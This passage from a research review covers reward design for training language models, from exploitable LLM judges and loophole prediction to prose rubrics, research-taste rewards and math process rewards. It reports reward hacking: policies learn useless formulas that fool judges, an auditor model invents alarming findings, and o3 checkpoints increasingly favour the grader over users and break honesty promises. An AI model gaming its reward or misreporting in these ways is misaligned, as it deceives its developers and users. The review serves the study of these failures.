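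It also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of ArenaHard, with different prompts and GPT-4.1 as the judge. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, where the judge compared its replies with those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI's much more capable o3 scored 92.4%, and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. From these scores alone, the small Llama model would seem to be one of the best models for creative writing on the list.

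The agreement test could not reveal this difference between the judges, because it used replies that other language models had written, and probably none of them resembled the formula. The policies' replies were useless, so their high gold scores are poor evidence that reasoning judges assess quality better. More likely, the smaller judges picked up the gold judge's blind spots by imitating its reasoning, so a policy that learned to fool one of them could also fool the gold judge. Policies trained against judges that had learned only from the scores exploited mistakes that the gold judge did not share. Results from the reasoning judges that skipped the imitation stage support this explanation, because their policies' high scores did not carry over to the gold judge. GPT-4.1 had the same weakness, but it and the gold judge both come from OpenAI, and judges from other companies might share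 fewer of their blind spots.

*Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, from a separate project at Meta, also found that a judge's test results can mislead. The project used the same recipe to train three 32-billion-parameter judges: one on replies from the policy itself, one on replies from a weaker model, and one on replies from a stronger model. All three became more accurate on replies like those they were trained on, but only the one trained on the policy's own replies improved the policy. Liu and colleagues had trained their judges only on other models' replies.

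Having the judge compare outputs does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When the reward scored each investigation separately, the model learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Asking a judge to compare two investigations was more robust. But when Liu and colleagues trained a Llama policy with a reasoning judge that compared replies, the policy learned an even more effective formula. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on Arena-Hard-V2's hard prompts, close to o3's 86.8%. The policy trained with separate scores had scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts.

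### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Every judge makes some mistakes, but a policy may never discover most of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which mistake a policy would exploit first. Their judges had a narrower job than rating chat. Each judge accepted or rejected an answer to a mathematics problem by comparing it with the known whole-number answer. Some judges also accepted certain replies that contained no answer, and the researchers studied 14 patterns of such replies.

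Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. The researchers multiplied these two rates to get the pattern's exposure, the number of wrongly rewarded replies to expect at each step. Their policies produced 256 replies per step, so

exposure = 256 × share of replies with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

The figures in this table are invented.

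| Pattern | Share of replies | Share accepted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 20% | 2.0 |
| B | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |
| C | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |

The formula predicts that the policy will exploit C first. A designer would worry most about B after testing only the judge, or about A after looking only at the policy's habits.

The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of about 175,000 replies, so the researchers planted them in the examples it learned from before reinforcement learning. Each pattern appeared in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. Together, the planted examples replaced about a quarter of the original ones.

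Lyu and colleagues then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges, for 300 steps each. Twenty-four runs combined four judges with hard and easy problems, nine tested three more judges on hard problems, and three used a policy with no planted patterns. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified six of these patterns, and the policy's habits alone would have identified two. In the other five runs, the exploited pattern, like C, ranked first on neither measure.

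Two smaller sets of runs tested the formula further. In six runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Exposure predicted correctly in all six. In four other runs, they blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, and in three of these, exposure correctly predicted which pattern was exploited first. These four runs also show that patching a judge has limits, since blocking the pattern exploited in an earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before another pattern took its place.

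A judge's accuracy on normal answers was again a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One judge scored 97.9% on the policy's normal answers, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from scored 93.3%, and the policy exploited it in only one. The more accurate judge also accepted some of the empty replies more often. Another judge accepted each of the patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it.

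All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems. GRPO calculates each reply's advantage relative to its group, so an undeserved reward produces a larger advantage when honest attempts usually fail. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of replies to hard problems and about 65% of replies to easy ones. The average accepted reply had an advantage of about 1.9 on the hard problems and 0.7 on the easy ones. A pattern that the judge accepts half the time would do better than the average reply on hard problems, so training would reinforce it there, but worse than average on easy ones, where training would discourage it. The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

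These results come from one small policy, with patterns that the researchers had planted. Exposure also predicts only the first flaw that the policy exploits. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first one. Liu and colleagues' policy would have been harder to predict, because its formula took hundreds of steps to emerge and an audit can only measure patterns that someone has thought to look for.

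Similar calculations can predict changes in milder habits. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predicting how a behaviour will spread, using its frequency before reinforcement learning and the size of its advantage under the reward. The developers used these predictions to adjust the reward and filter out habits such as unnecessary formatting. A habit can spread without causing the higher reward. In a simple simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait that the reward ignored became more common because it tended to accompany good actions, though a trait that never appeared could not spread.

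### Learning what the grader wants

During training, a grader, which can be a program or a language model, scores the model's output. A model that makes a habit of working out what the grader rewards could earn higher rewards on many kinds of task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

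A reward-seeking model is hard to recognize from its behaviour, because it acts the same way as a faithful one if the grader rewards exactly what the developers want. The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs that would make the two behave differently. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and that users preferred single ones. The other learned the reverse. The choice has no effect on how the code runs, so if each copy adopts the style it associates with the grader, the model is following the grader's preference over its users'.

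The documents need to describe both preferences, because if they mentioned only the grader's, a helpful model might reasonably assume that users wanted the same thing. The researchers also trained models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and tested them with it. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. When the conflict in the documents was between parties other than the grader, such as users and developers, the results changed much less over the run.

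In another test, the model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. The later version was therefore more honest when it believed its developers wanted the task finished and the grader wanted honesty. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the coding and honesty tasks they tested. They also tested versions of o3 that had received no safety training, so the results do not describe the version OpenAI released.

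The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a small attempt to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Olmo 3 did not become more reward-seeking.

If the effect occurs in other models, it limits what a better reward can achieve. A perfectly accurate grader would give a reward-seeking model and a faithful one the same scores, so training would not favor the faithful one. The difference would appear only later, when the grader is absent or makes a mistake that the model can predict.

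The essay *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 1,000 chances to earn a reward, while the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards has 10,000. With 100 kinds of task, the trick has only 100 chances and the general strategy still has 10,000.

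In the essay's toy model, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still come to dominate if training was varied enough. Developers often add variety so that a model cannot rely on a shortcut that works in only one setting. If the hypothesis holds for real models, adding variety could make reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives researchers a mathematical framework for testing such arguments by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

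## Academic and literary prose: whose judgement the reward copies

Competent readers disagree about prose, so their average opinion may be the wrong thing to reward. Suppose half of a magazine's readers like spare stories and half like ornate ones. The ratings below, out of 10, are invented.

| Story | Readers who like spare prose | Readers who like ornate prose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare | 9 | 3 | 6 |
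| Ornate | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| In between | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A reward equal to the average rating scores the third story highest, though it is nobody's first choice. Giving each group the story it likes would raise the average to 9. The designer has to decide whose judgement the reward should copy.

### Judges that prefer the model's version

In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the reward copies the judgement of expert authors. The researchers, most of them at Meta, removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer-science papers and asked a language model to write a replacement of about the same length. Without a length limit, models wrote up to three times as much as the original authors, which tended to raise the models' scores.

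Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 took turns as writer and judge. Each judge saw the original and the model's version in both orders and was told not to assume that either was the original. The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. On rubrics that a model had written for each paper, the model's version scored higher every time.

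Those rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. A replacement that summarised the whole paper therefore scored well, while an author who had deliberately left details for later lost points. Mahmoud and colleagues suspected a similar bias towards coverage in medical rubrics. Gureckis Lab's *The cost of AI Over-Gloss* (2026) describes the same fault in papers that people write and AI polishes. Adding a table or analysis with AI takes almost no effort, so authors find it hard to leave one out.

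### Fitting rubrics to expert writing

Meta's remedy is Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics (RL-XAR). It revises the instructions for writing rubrics until the rubrics score experts above models. The first trial used 13 papers, eight for fitting and five for checking:

1. A model reads a paper with one section missing and writes four to six weighted criteria for that section.
2. A judge marks the author's section and a model's replacement against the criteria, and a program lowers the score of any version that misses the target length by too much.
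3. The researchers subtract the replacement's score from the author's to get the gap.
4. Another model, the optimizer, sees the instructions, the gaps and the judge's reasons. It rewrites the instructions to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".
5. After seven rounds, the researchers keep the instructions that worked best.

On the five papers kept for checking, the gap started at −4.2 points out of 10 and peaked at +2.76 in the fifth round. Most of the change came from lower scores for the model, whose average fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the authors' average rose only from 3.4 to 5.0.

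The best instructions gave the most weight to keeping each section to its own purpose. For example, an abstract should contain "no exact numeric results beyond broad gains". One minor lapse limited the score on the main criterion to 5 out of 10. The rule against exact numbers is debatable, since many good abstracts state their main result as a number.

The choice of experts is also open to question. For academic prose, Li and colleagues had Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta language model, rate 400 papers for writing quality and used the 13 it rated highest, so the standard came partly from a language model. For fiction, they relied on human credentials, using novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners. For encyclopedia writing, they used Wikipedia articles that editors had marked "Good" or "Featured".

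They also applied the fitted rubrics to papers of low, medium and high writing quality. The authors outscored GPT-5.6 by 0.37, 0.95 and 1.39 points respectively. This lead should grow with writing quality if the rubrics measure it, but if Muse Spark also sorted these papers, the result shows only that the rubrics match Muse Spark's judgement.

### What training against the rubrics gained

Li and colleagues argue that standard reinforcement learning is enough to produce superhuman writing, and that the reward has held it back. They used GRPO to train the open model Qwen3.5-27B, while a larger Qwen model applied the rubrics. After one round of training, they fitted new rubrics to expose the trained model's remaining faults and trained it again on both sets, keeping a third set for testing. GPT-5.6 marked the results below on a scale where the original authors score 10.

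| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The first round raised the score on the training rubrics, sharply lowered the score on the second set and left the score on the third unchanged. This looks like over-optimisation, and the second round corrected it. Li and colleagues rank each writer by its lowest score, which puts the trained model first, at 9.6, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 9.4. However, Opus 5.5 got its lowest score on rubrics that Qwen had trained on, and the two tied on the third set, which neither had trained on.

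Under the second set of rubrics, eight of the ten models tested scored higher than the human authors. Rubrics fitted to one model's faults may therefore capture little of how experts differ from other models.

After one round of training, Qwen's score for continuing a story rose from 2.8 to 8.2, while the best of the other models scored 6.8. Its score for Wikipedia sections rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9. Li and colleagues partly blame the judge used in training, which may have been too weak for this task. Both gains are measured against the untrained model rather than one trained on ordinary rubrics, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from fitting the rubrics to experts.

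The rubrics also missed a large change in sentence length. The authors' sentences averaged 17 words, the untrained model's 13 and the trained model's 27. Li and colleagues then added a fixed program that compared 12 features of each passage, such as sentence length and punctuation, with the author's original. They multiplied the rubric score by the average match. Training with this combined reward brought the average sentence down to 20 words and left the rubric score at 8.2. A program can therefore check part of an author's style, but text with matching sentence lengths can still be dull.

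### Thirty-eight human judgements

Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Jason Weston, one of the Meta researchers, announced the work in September 2026 with the words "Claim: we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". "Slop" is a common name for poor AI-generated text. The human evidence is 38 blind comparisons between the trained and untrained Qwen models. The researchers preferred the trained model in 16 of 18 comparisons on sections of their own papers and in 19 of 20 on stories.

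Luck is unlikely to explain the trained model's wins. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for its win rate run from about 65% to 99% for papers and from 75% to nearly 100% for stories. The choice of raters is a bigger problem. The researchers who served as raters knew their own papers well, but they also knew which faults the training was meant to remove. One was the untrained model's tendency to write a miniature paper, and a rater who recognized it could guess which model had written each version.

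The studies also never compared the trained model's writing with the most important alternatives, an expert's original and a leading model's version. The 38 judgements are good preliminary evidence that training improved a mid-sized model, but that improvement is far from solving the problem. Li and colleagues describe the studies as small and preliminary, and found faults in the trained model's sections too.

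In principle, training should continue until the optimizer can no longer find a gap between the experts' writing and the model's, but the optimizer may miss a gap that still exists. As optimizers, Opus 5 and Kimi K2.6 both found rubrics that favoured the experts' writing over Muse Spark's. Muse Spark had difficulty doing so when it was the optimizer, and a developer who relied on it might have concluded that there was nothing left to improve.

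### Learning from editors' changes

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, took their reward from the changes that trained writers made to AI-generated paragraphs. They used 1,282 pairs of original and edited paragraphs, each with quality scores from 1 to 10. An edited paragraph keeps much of the original's content, so comparing the two separates writing from content better than comparing unrelated texts does. Although the resulting reward model had trained only on paragraphs with all of the edits or none, each further edit raised the median score it gave by about 0.2.

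To test it, the researchers had language models write 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. A model trained on the edits produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the reward model picked the best. Nine experienced writers then ranked the draft, a random revision and the reward model's choice. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best.

Overall, the writers' preferences matched the reward model's 66% of the time, and 72.2% when its scores differed by more than one point. An individual writer agreed with it only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. Small differences in score are therefore mostly noise, which GRPO can amplify when all the replies in a group score about the same.

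The study used the reward model only to choose among 20 revisions. Reinforcement learning would exploit the model's flaws far more, so the study does not show how well the model would work as a training reward.

### Learning from readers' votes

Online votes are a much cheaper source of opinions than professional writers. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) pairs stories that people wrote for the same prompt on a Reddit forum, and counts the one with more upvotes as better. The researchers removed stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs with similar totals. They also required the winner to have been posted later, so it could not have won just by being online longer. Longer stories won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers discarded pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

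The best ready-made judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), agreed with the votes on 73% of 2,480 test pairs. Reward models trained on about 44,000 other pairs reached 78%. Training judges to explain their reasoning before choosing lowered agreement to 72%.

The reward model did much worse with new stories and new readers. Two OpenAI models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each set. When 46 crowd-workers compared the two, they preferred the reward model's top choice only 56.4% of the time. This is only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance, though Fein and colleagues present it as validation. The AI-generated stories may have been too similar for readers to tell apart, or the reward model may have learned preferences particular to the forum. In a sample the researchers read, winning stories often had a twist, a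 joke or clever wordplay.

### Is the human text the better text?

Meta's method assumes that an expert's text is better than a model's. A rubric fitted this way could reward human authorship instead of quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues' benchmark, which combines five collections of comparisons, shows how easily the two can be confused. For three of those collections, the table gives the percentage of pairs in which each system chose the text that the benchmark counts as better. Guessing would score 50%.

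| System | Human text against AI text | Two human texts | Crowd's choice between AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 47.7 | 55.4 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 67.5 | 59.6 |
| Pangram, an AI detector | 100.0 | 47.3 | 48.4 |
| Reward model trained on edits | 99.8 | 67.3 | 51.0 |

Pangram only estimates whether a machine wrote a text, yet it got a perfect score in the first column, so a high score there is not evidence of literary judgement. The second column is more informative because the right answer can't be inferred from authorship. The edit-based reward model beat Pangram by 20 points there, so it had learned something about quality, but it did no better than o3.

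In a later experiment, a retrained version of the reward model gave passages by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, compared with 4.8 to 6.6 for passages that language models wrote from short prompts. But the new training data had partly built this ranking into the reward, because it included 100 paragraphs by five such authors, each with a fixed score of 10, and 80 by creative-writing students, each with 7.5.

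Ordinary readers do not always prefer a famous author's prose to a model's. In a *New York Times* quiz described in *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, readers split evenly between an excerpt from the novel *Blood Meridian* and a version by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude worked from the original, so the quiz tested Claude's style more than its inventiveness.

Knowing who wrote a text also changes how people judge it. Princeton CDH's *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin asked 556 people and a panel of language models to judge stylistic rewrites, sometimes with false author labels. The same text received significantly different ratings when labelled as human or AI writing. Comparisons meant to test quality should therefore hide the author, as Meta's did.

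### Experts or ordinary readers

The edit-based reward model predicted the crowd's choices little better than guessing would. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that crowd ratings may be noisy, but the crowd may also want something different from what experts want. Of the systems in the table, o3 predicted the crowd best, yet it agreed with experts on only 41.4% of the pairs built from edited paragraphs, compared with 72.6% for the edit-based model. Training a model on one group's preferences may therefore do little to satisfy the other.

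The intended audience can sometimes determine whose judgement the reward should copy. Researchers are the main readers of a journal article, so their judgement is a natural target, while a site for amateur fiction might reasonably follow its readers' votes. Even then, a rubric may not capture what the experts value. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written research papers, reports that its rubrics matched all 41 expert verdicts on whether a paper had followed the requested direction, but missed the most on papers that drew the most criticism. One expert complained that a paper did not tell a story, which a criterion could hardly have captured.

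A designer can also use several standards. Meta fitted separate rubrics for papers, stories and Wikipedia articles. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) supports this approach, as it found that the qualities that lead people to judge text as slop vary in importance between domains. Readers of the same kind of text can still disagree, as the magazine's readers do. Separate rewards for spare and ornate prose would serve both groups, but the designer would need ratings from each, and the model would need some indication of which group it was writing for. Meta's story task avoids this problem because the model continues an existing novel, so the author's style sets the standard. People who ask a chatbot for a new story often give it no style to follow.

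## Research ideas: outcomes that take years to appear

A research idea may take months to test, and its influence on other researchers may take years to show. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt long before that. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a model write eight plans for each of 6,872 research goals in machine learning, so a single pass through the goals would require about 55,000 scores. Researchers therefore reward a stand-in that they can measure now and expect to accompany later success.

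### Citations

Citations are the most plentiful stand-in, because millions of older papers already have them. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a paper's impact as the total number of citations it can expect over all future years. Nobody can observe that total, so the study uses the citations each paper had received so far.

The dataset contains 720,341 pairs of papers, drawn from 2.1 million published up to the end of 2024. In each pair, one paper has significantly more citations than the other. Both come from the same field and about the same time, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others.

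The researchers used GRPO to train a model called Scientific Judge on these pairs. The model read the titles and abstracts of both papers, reasoned in writing and named the paper it expected to have more citations. It received a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. A program can check which paper has more citations but not which has the better idea, so the method depends on how often the more cited paper also has the better idea.

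The best version of the judge, with 30 billion parameters, was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%. An answer counted only if the judge chose the right paper whichever one it was shown first, so random guessing would score about 25%. The judge did equally well on papers from 2025, which it had not trained on, but those papers had had little time to collect citations, so that result reflects early attention more than lasting influence.

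*TastyBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark based on how quickly papers collect citations, suggests that citation speed is a flawed measure of research taste. One obvious flaw is that a modest paper on a crowded topic can collect citations faster than an excellent paper on a neglected one, because more researchers could cite it. In an example from Tong and colleagues, the judge preferred a paper on an optimization algorithm to one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that algorithms would stay relevant for longer. This prediction is about topics and has little to do with the merits of either idea.

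Citations also depend partly on how well known the researchers are. The judge did not see authors' names, but well-known researchers may work on recognizable topics. Tong and colleagues therefore tested the judge on 541 pairs in which both papers had links to the same academic, and on 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training raised the accuracy of the two models they tested by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these pairs, compared with 13.0 and 19.2 points on the main test. The judge had learned something beyond authorship and topic, but the smaller gains suggest that those two factors explain part of its success, unless the matched pairs were harder for other reasons.

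A second model, Scientific Thinker, learned to propose ideas. It read the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and wrote a title and abstract for a follow-up. A 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge supplied the reward by comparing ideas in pairs, as in Motwani and colleagues' training on stories.

Three other language models voted on which ideas had more potential impact. They chose the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas over the untrained model's for 81.5% of 200 papers. When the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citations, the figure was 73.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from training against a language model's judgments, even without citation data, which added 8.5 percentage points.

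The evaluation is weak evidence that the ideas would have had more impact, because nobody carried them out and it relied mainly on language models. Scientific Judge had also learned from the abstracts of finished papers, which usually report results. A new idea has no results yet, so a policy could earn rewards by making attractive, untested claims.

### Rubrics from published papers

A published paper describes a problem that researchers faced and a solution that satisfied its reviewers. Goel and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had a language model read each paper and write a research goal, 15 criteria for a good plan and a reference solution. A second model kept the best 10 criteria. The instructions ruled out criteria that required particular results, since nobody could have predicted those.

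One goal is to find a way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some criteria in its rubric repeat the goal's requirements, such as that the method must work without human help. Others seem to come from the paper's solution. For example, the method should learn by trial and error, and should decide when to stop revising by comparing successive versions of the documentation. A plan that instead worked from the tools' source code would lose points on these criteria, even if it produced better documentation. The rubric therefore rewards similarity to the published solution as well as quality.

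A frozen copy of the 30-billion-parameter starting model graded the plans. It had access to the rubric and the reference solution, which were hidden from the policy. The grader counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding needless cost. The reward was the share of criteria met, with a penalty for plans longer than 750 words.

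The researchers then recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare the trained and untrained models' plans for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each judgement.

| Question | Preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the goal's requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
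| Which investigates more soundly? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

This is better evidence than the votes on Scientific Thinker's ideas because people with relevant expertise spent 225 hours on it, but they were still predicting how the plans would turn out.

The low score for feasibility reflects a weakness in the grader. As training went on, the grader scored the plans higher for efficiency, while Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger judge not used in training, scored them lower. The two judges' overall scores also began to diverge after about 120 steps, as the plans filled with superfluous detail. Goel and colleagues used the checkpoint from step 100.

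Much of what the model learned was general. Training a version on goals from medical papers raised its rubric scores on machine-learning goals by a relative 15%, although the two fields need very different experiments. The model probably learned from the reward to be thorough and specific more than it learned any field's methods.

Rewarding resemblance would do the most harm if the best ideas looked unlike other researchers' work. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals using only literature from before 2026, and the researchers measured how much of the ideas in papers published in 2026 also appeared in the proposals. When the researchers compared the 2026 papers with one another in the same way, the overlap was only 10.5% to 13.9%, depending on the field. The overlap between the models' proposals and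 the papers was about 18% as high.

Experts who reviewed a sample of the proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to those that no 2026 paper resembled. For these models, an unusual proposal was more often a weak idea than an original one that researchers had overlooked. Rewarding resemblance might therefore improve the average proposal but discourage the occasional good one that nobody else would have thought of. The experts may also share their field's fashions and so underrate such proposals.

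### Expert opinion

Developers can also ask experts directly which ideas are better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could predict experts' opinions of AI safety research ideas. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

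Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% when the researcher was strongly confident. The benchmark keeps only these confident judgements, and only pairs that the researcher scored at least two points apart. This left the 92 clearest pairs, on which other researchers' scores matched the label an estimated 77% of the time.

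These labels took 90 hours of researchers' time, or about one hour for each pair in the benchmark. Each researcher had about 30 minutes per question, including discussion. That is only ten minutes per proposal, which one reader of *TASTE* objected is too little to form a considered opinion. The same reader thought the language models also had too few resources, since they wrote little reasoning and could not search the web.

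More time would help with the 17% of disagreements that, according to Baig and colleagues, arose because one researcher had misread the proposal. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success. A reward based on these labels would reflect the expectations and priorities of whoever supplied them. When Baig and colleagues showed language models examples of earlier judgements, the models often judged proposals only by whether they used techniques that particular researchers liked. A policy trained on such a reward could learn to propose those techniques because those researchers like them.

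The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs, narrowly better than chance. No other model was clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points, which is too uncertain to rank the models reliably.

Some of the errors occurred in the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Models tended to favour the proposal that answered it better, although the researchers' instructions, which the models also saw, said not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, which implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 right. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 points.

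Nobody carried out the proposals, so matching every label would only show that a model agreed with the researchers' opinions. Opinions about untested ideas can mislead. Zhong and colleagues cite studies by Chenglei Si and others in which AI-written ideas had an initial advantage in experts' ratings that shrank once researchers carried the ideas out.

### Experiments that return a score

Some research questions can be answered much faster. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) contains eight tasks from AI research, in areas such as choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each task has a numerical measure of success that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed copy of Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI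 chip.

The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. They measured how much computing time a model needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282, including computing, while the experts' attempts cost an average of $9,123.

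Claude Opus 5, an older model, scored near chance on TASTE but roughly matched the best experts on four TasteVal tasks, with a multiplier of 1.12. These results are compatible because the two benchmarks test different decisions.

| | TASTE | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which of two proposals is better | Which experiment to run next |
| Research problem | Usually different for the two proposals | The same throughout |
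| Feedback along the way | None | A score after each completed experiment |
| Measure of success | Agreement with a researcher's preference | Score on hidden test data |

A model can do well on TasteVal even if many of its first guesses are poor, because it can test ideas and drop those that score badly. On TASTE, it has to predict which of two proposals a particular group of people will value, without being able to test either.

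The subject matter probably does not explain the difference. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner also studied AI safety research, but they gave AI agents public benchmarks for problems such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten problems they worked on. Models can therefore make progress on safety when a benchmark measures it, even though they are poor at predicting which safety proposals experts will prefer.

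Jaffe and Sherburn also tested models on four tasks without giving them scores along the way. The models knew there would be a final test but not how it worked. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. If these estimates are right, having a measure of progress helped about as much as doubling the computing time. Four tasks are too few to be confident of that, and neither drop was statistically significant. The human baseline also came from experts who could see their scores, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people working under the same conditions.

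In almost all these runs, the models built their own tests to replace the missing score. Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected in the final test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its tests often predicted the final score poorly. Both models had to choose a measure of success before they could work toward it, and Opus 5, the stronger model, seems to have chosen better.

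Even with a visible score, TasteVal mostly rewards improvements to known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either. The benchmark also starts after someone has chosen the problem, so a model gets the same credit for solving a trivial problem as for solving an important one.

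## Mathematical reasoning: scoring the answer or scoring the steps

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, it is clear what a good outcome is, so any difficulty in designing the reward lies in dividing credit among the steps. This makes mathematics a useful control for tasks that cannot be checked automatically. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, while a process reward scores each step. If models needed process rewards to reason well, designing the reward would be hard even in mathematics, because someone would have to decide what each step is worth.

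### Two early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared scoring the answer with scoring the steps on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. It measured how often a 70-billion-parameter model gave a wrong answer, and how often a right answer came from flawed working. In one problem, a man changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly answered 12, but its working included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

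Some models learned mainly from whether their final answers were right, and others began by imitating human solutions. Each model then attempted a problem 96 times and either took the most common answer or used a reward model to choose one. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final answer will be right. A process reward model learns from human labels to predict whether every step so far is correct.

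| Training | How the model chose | Wrong answers | Right answers with flawed working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
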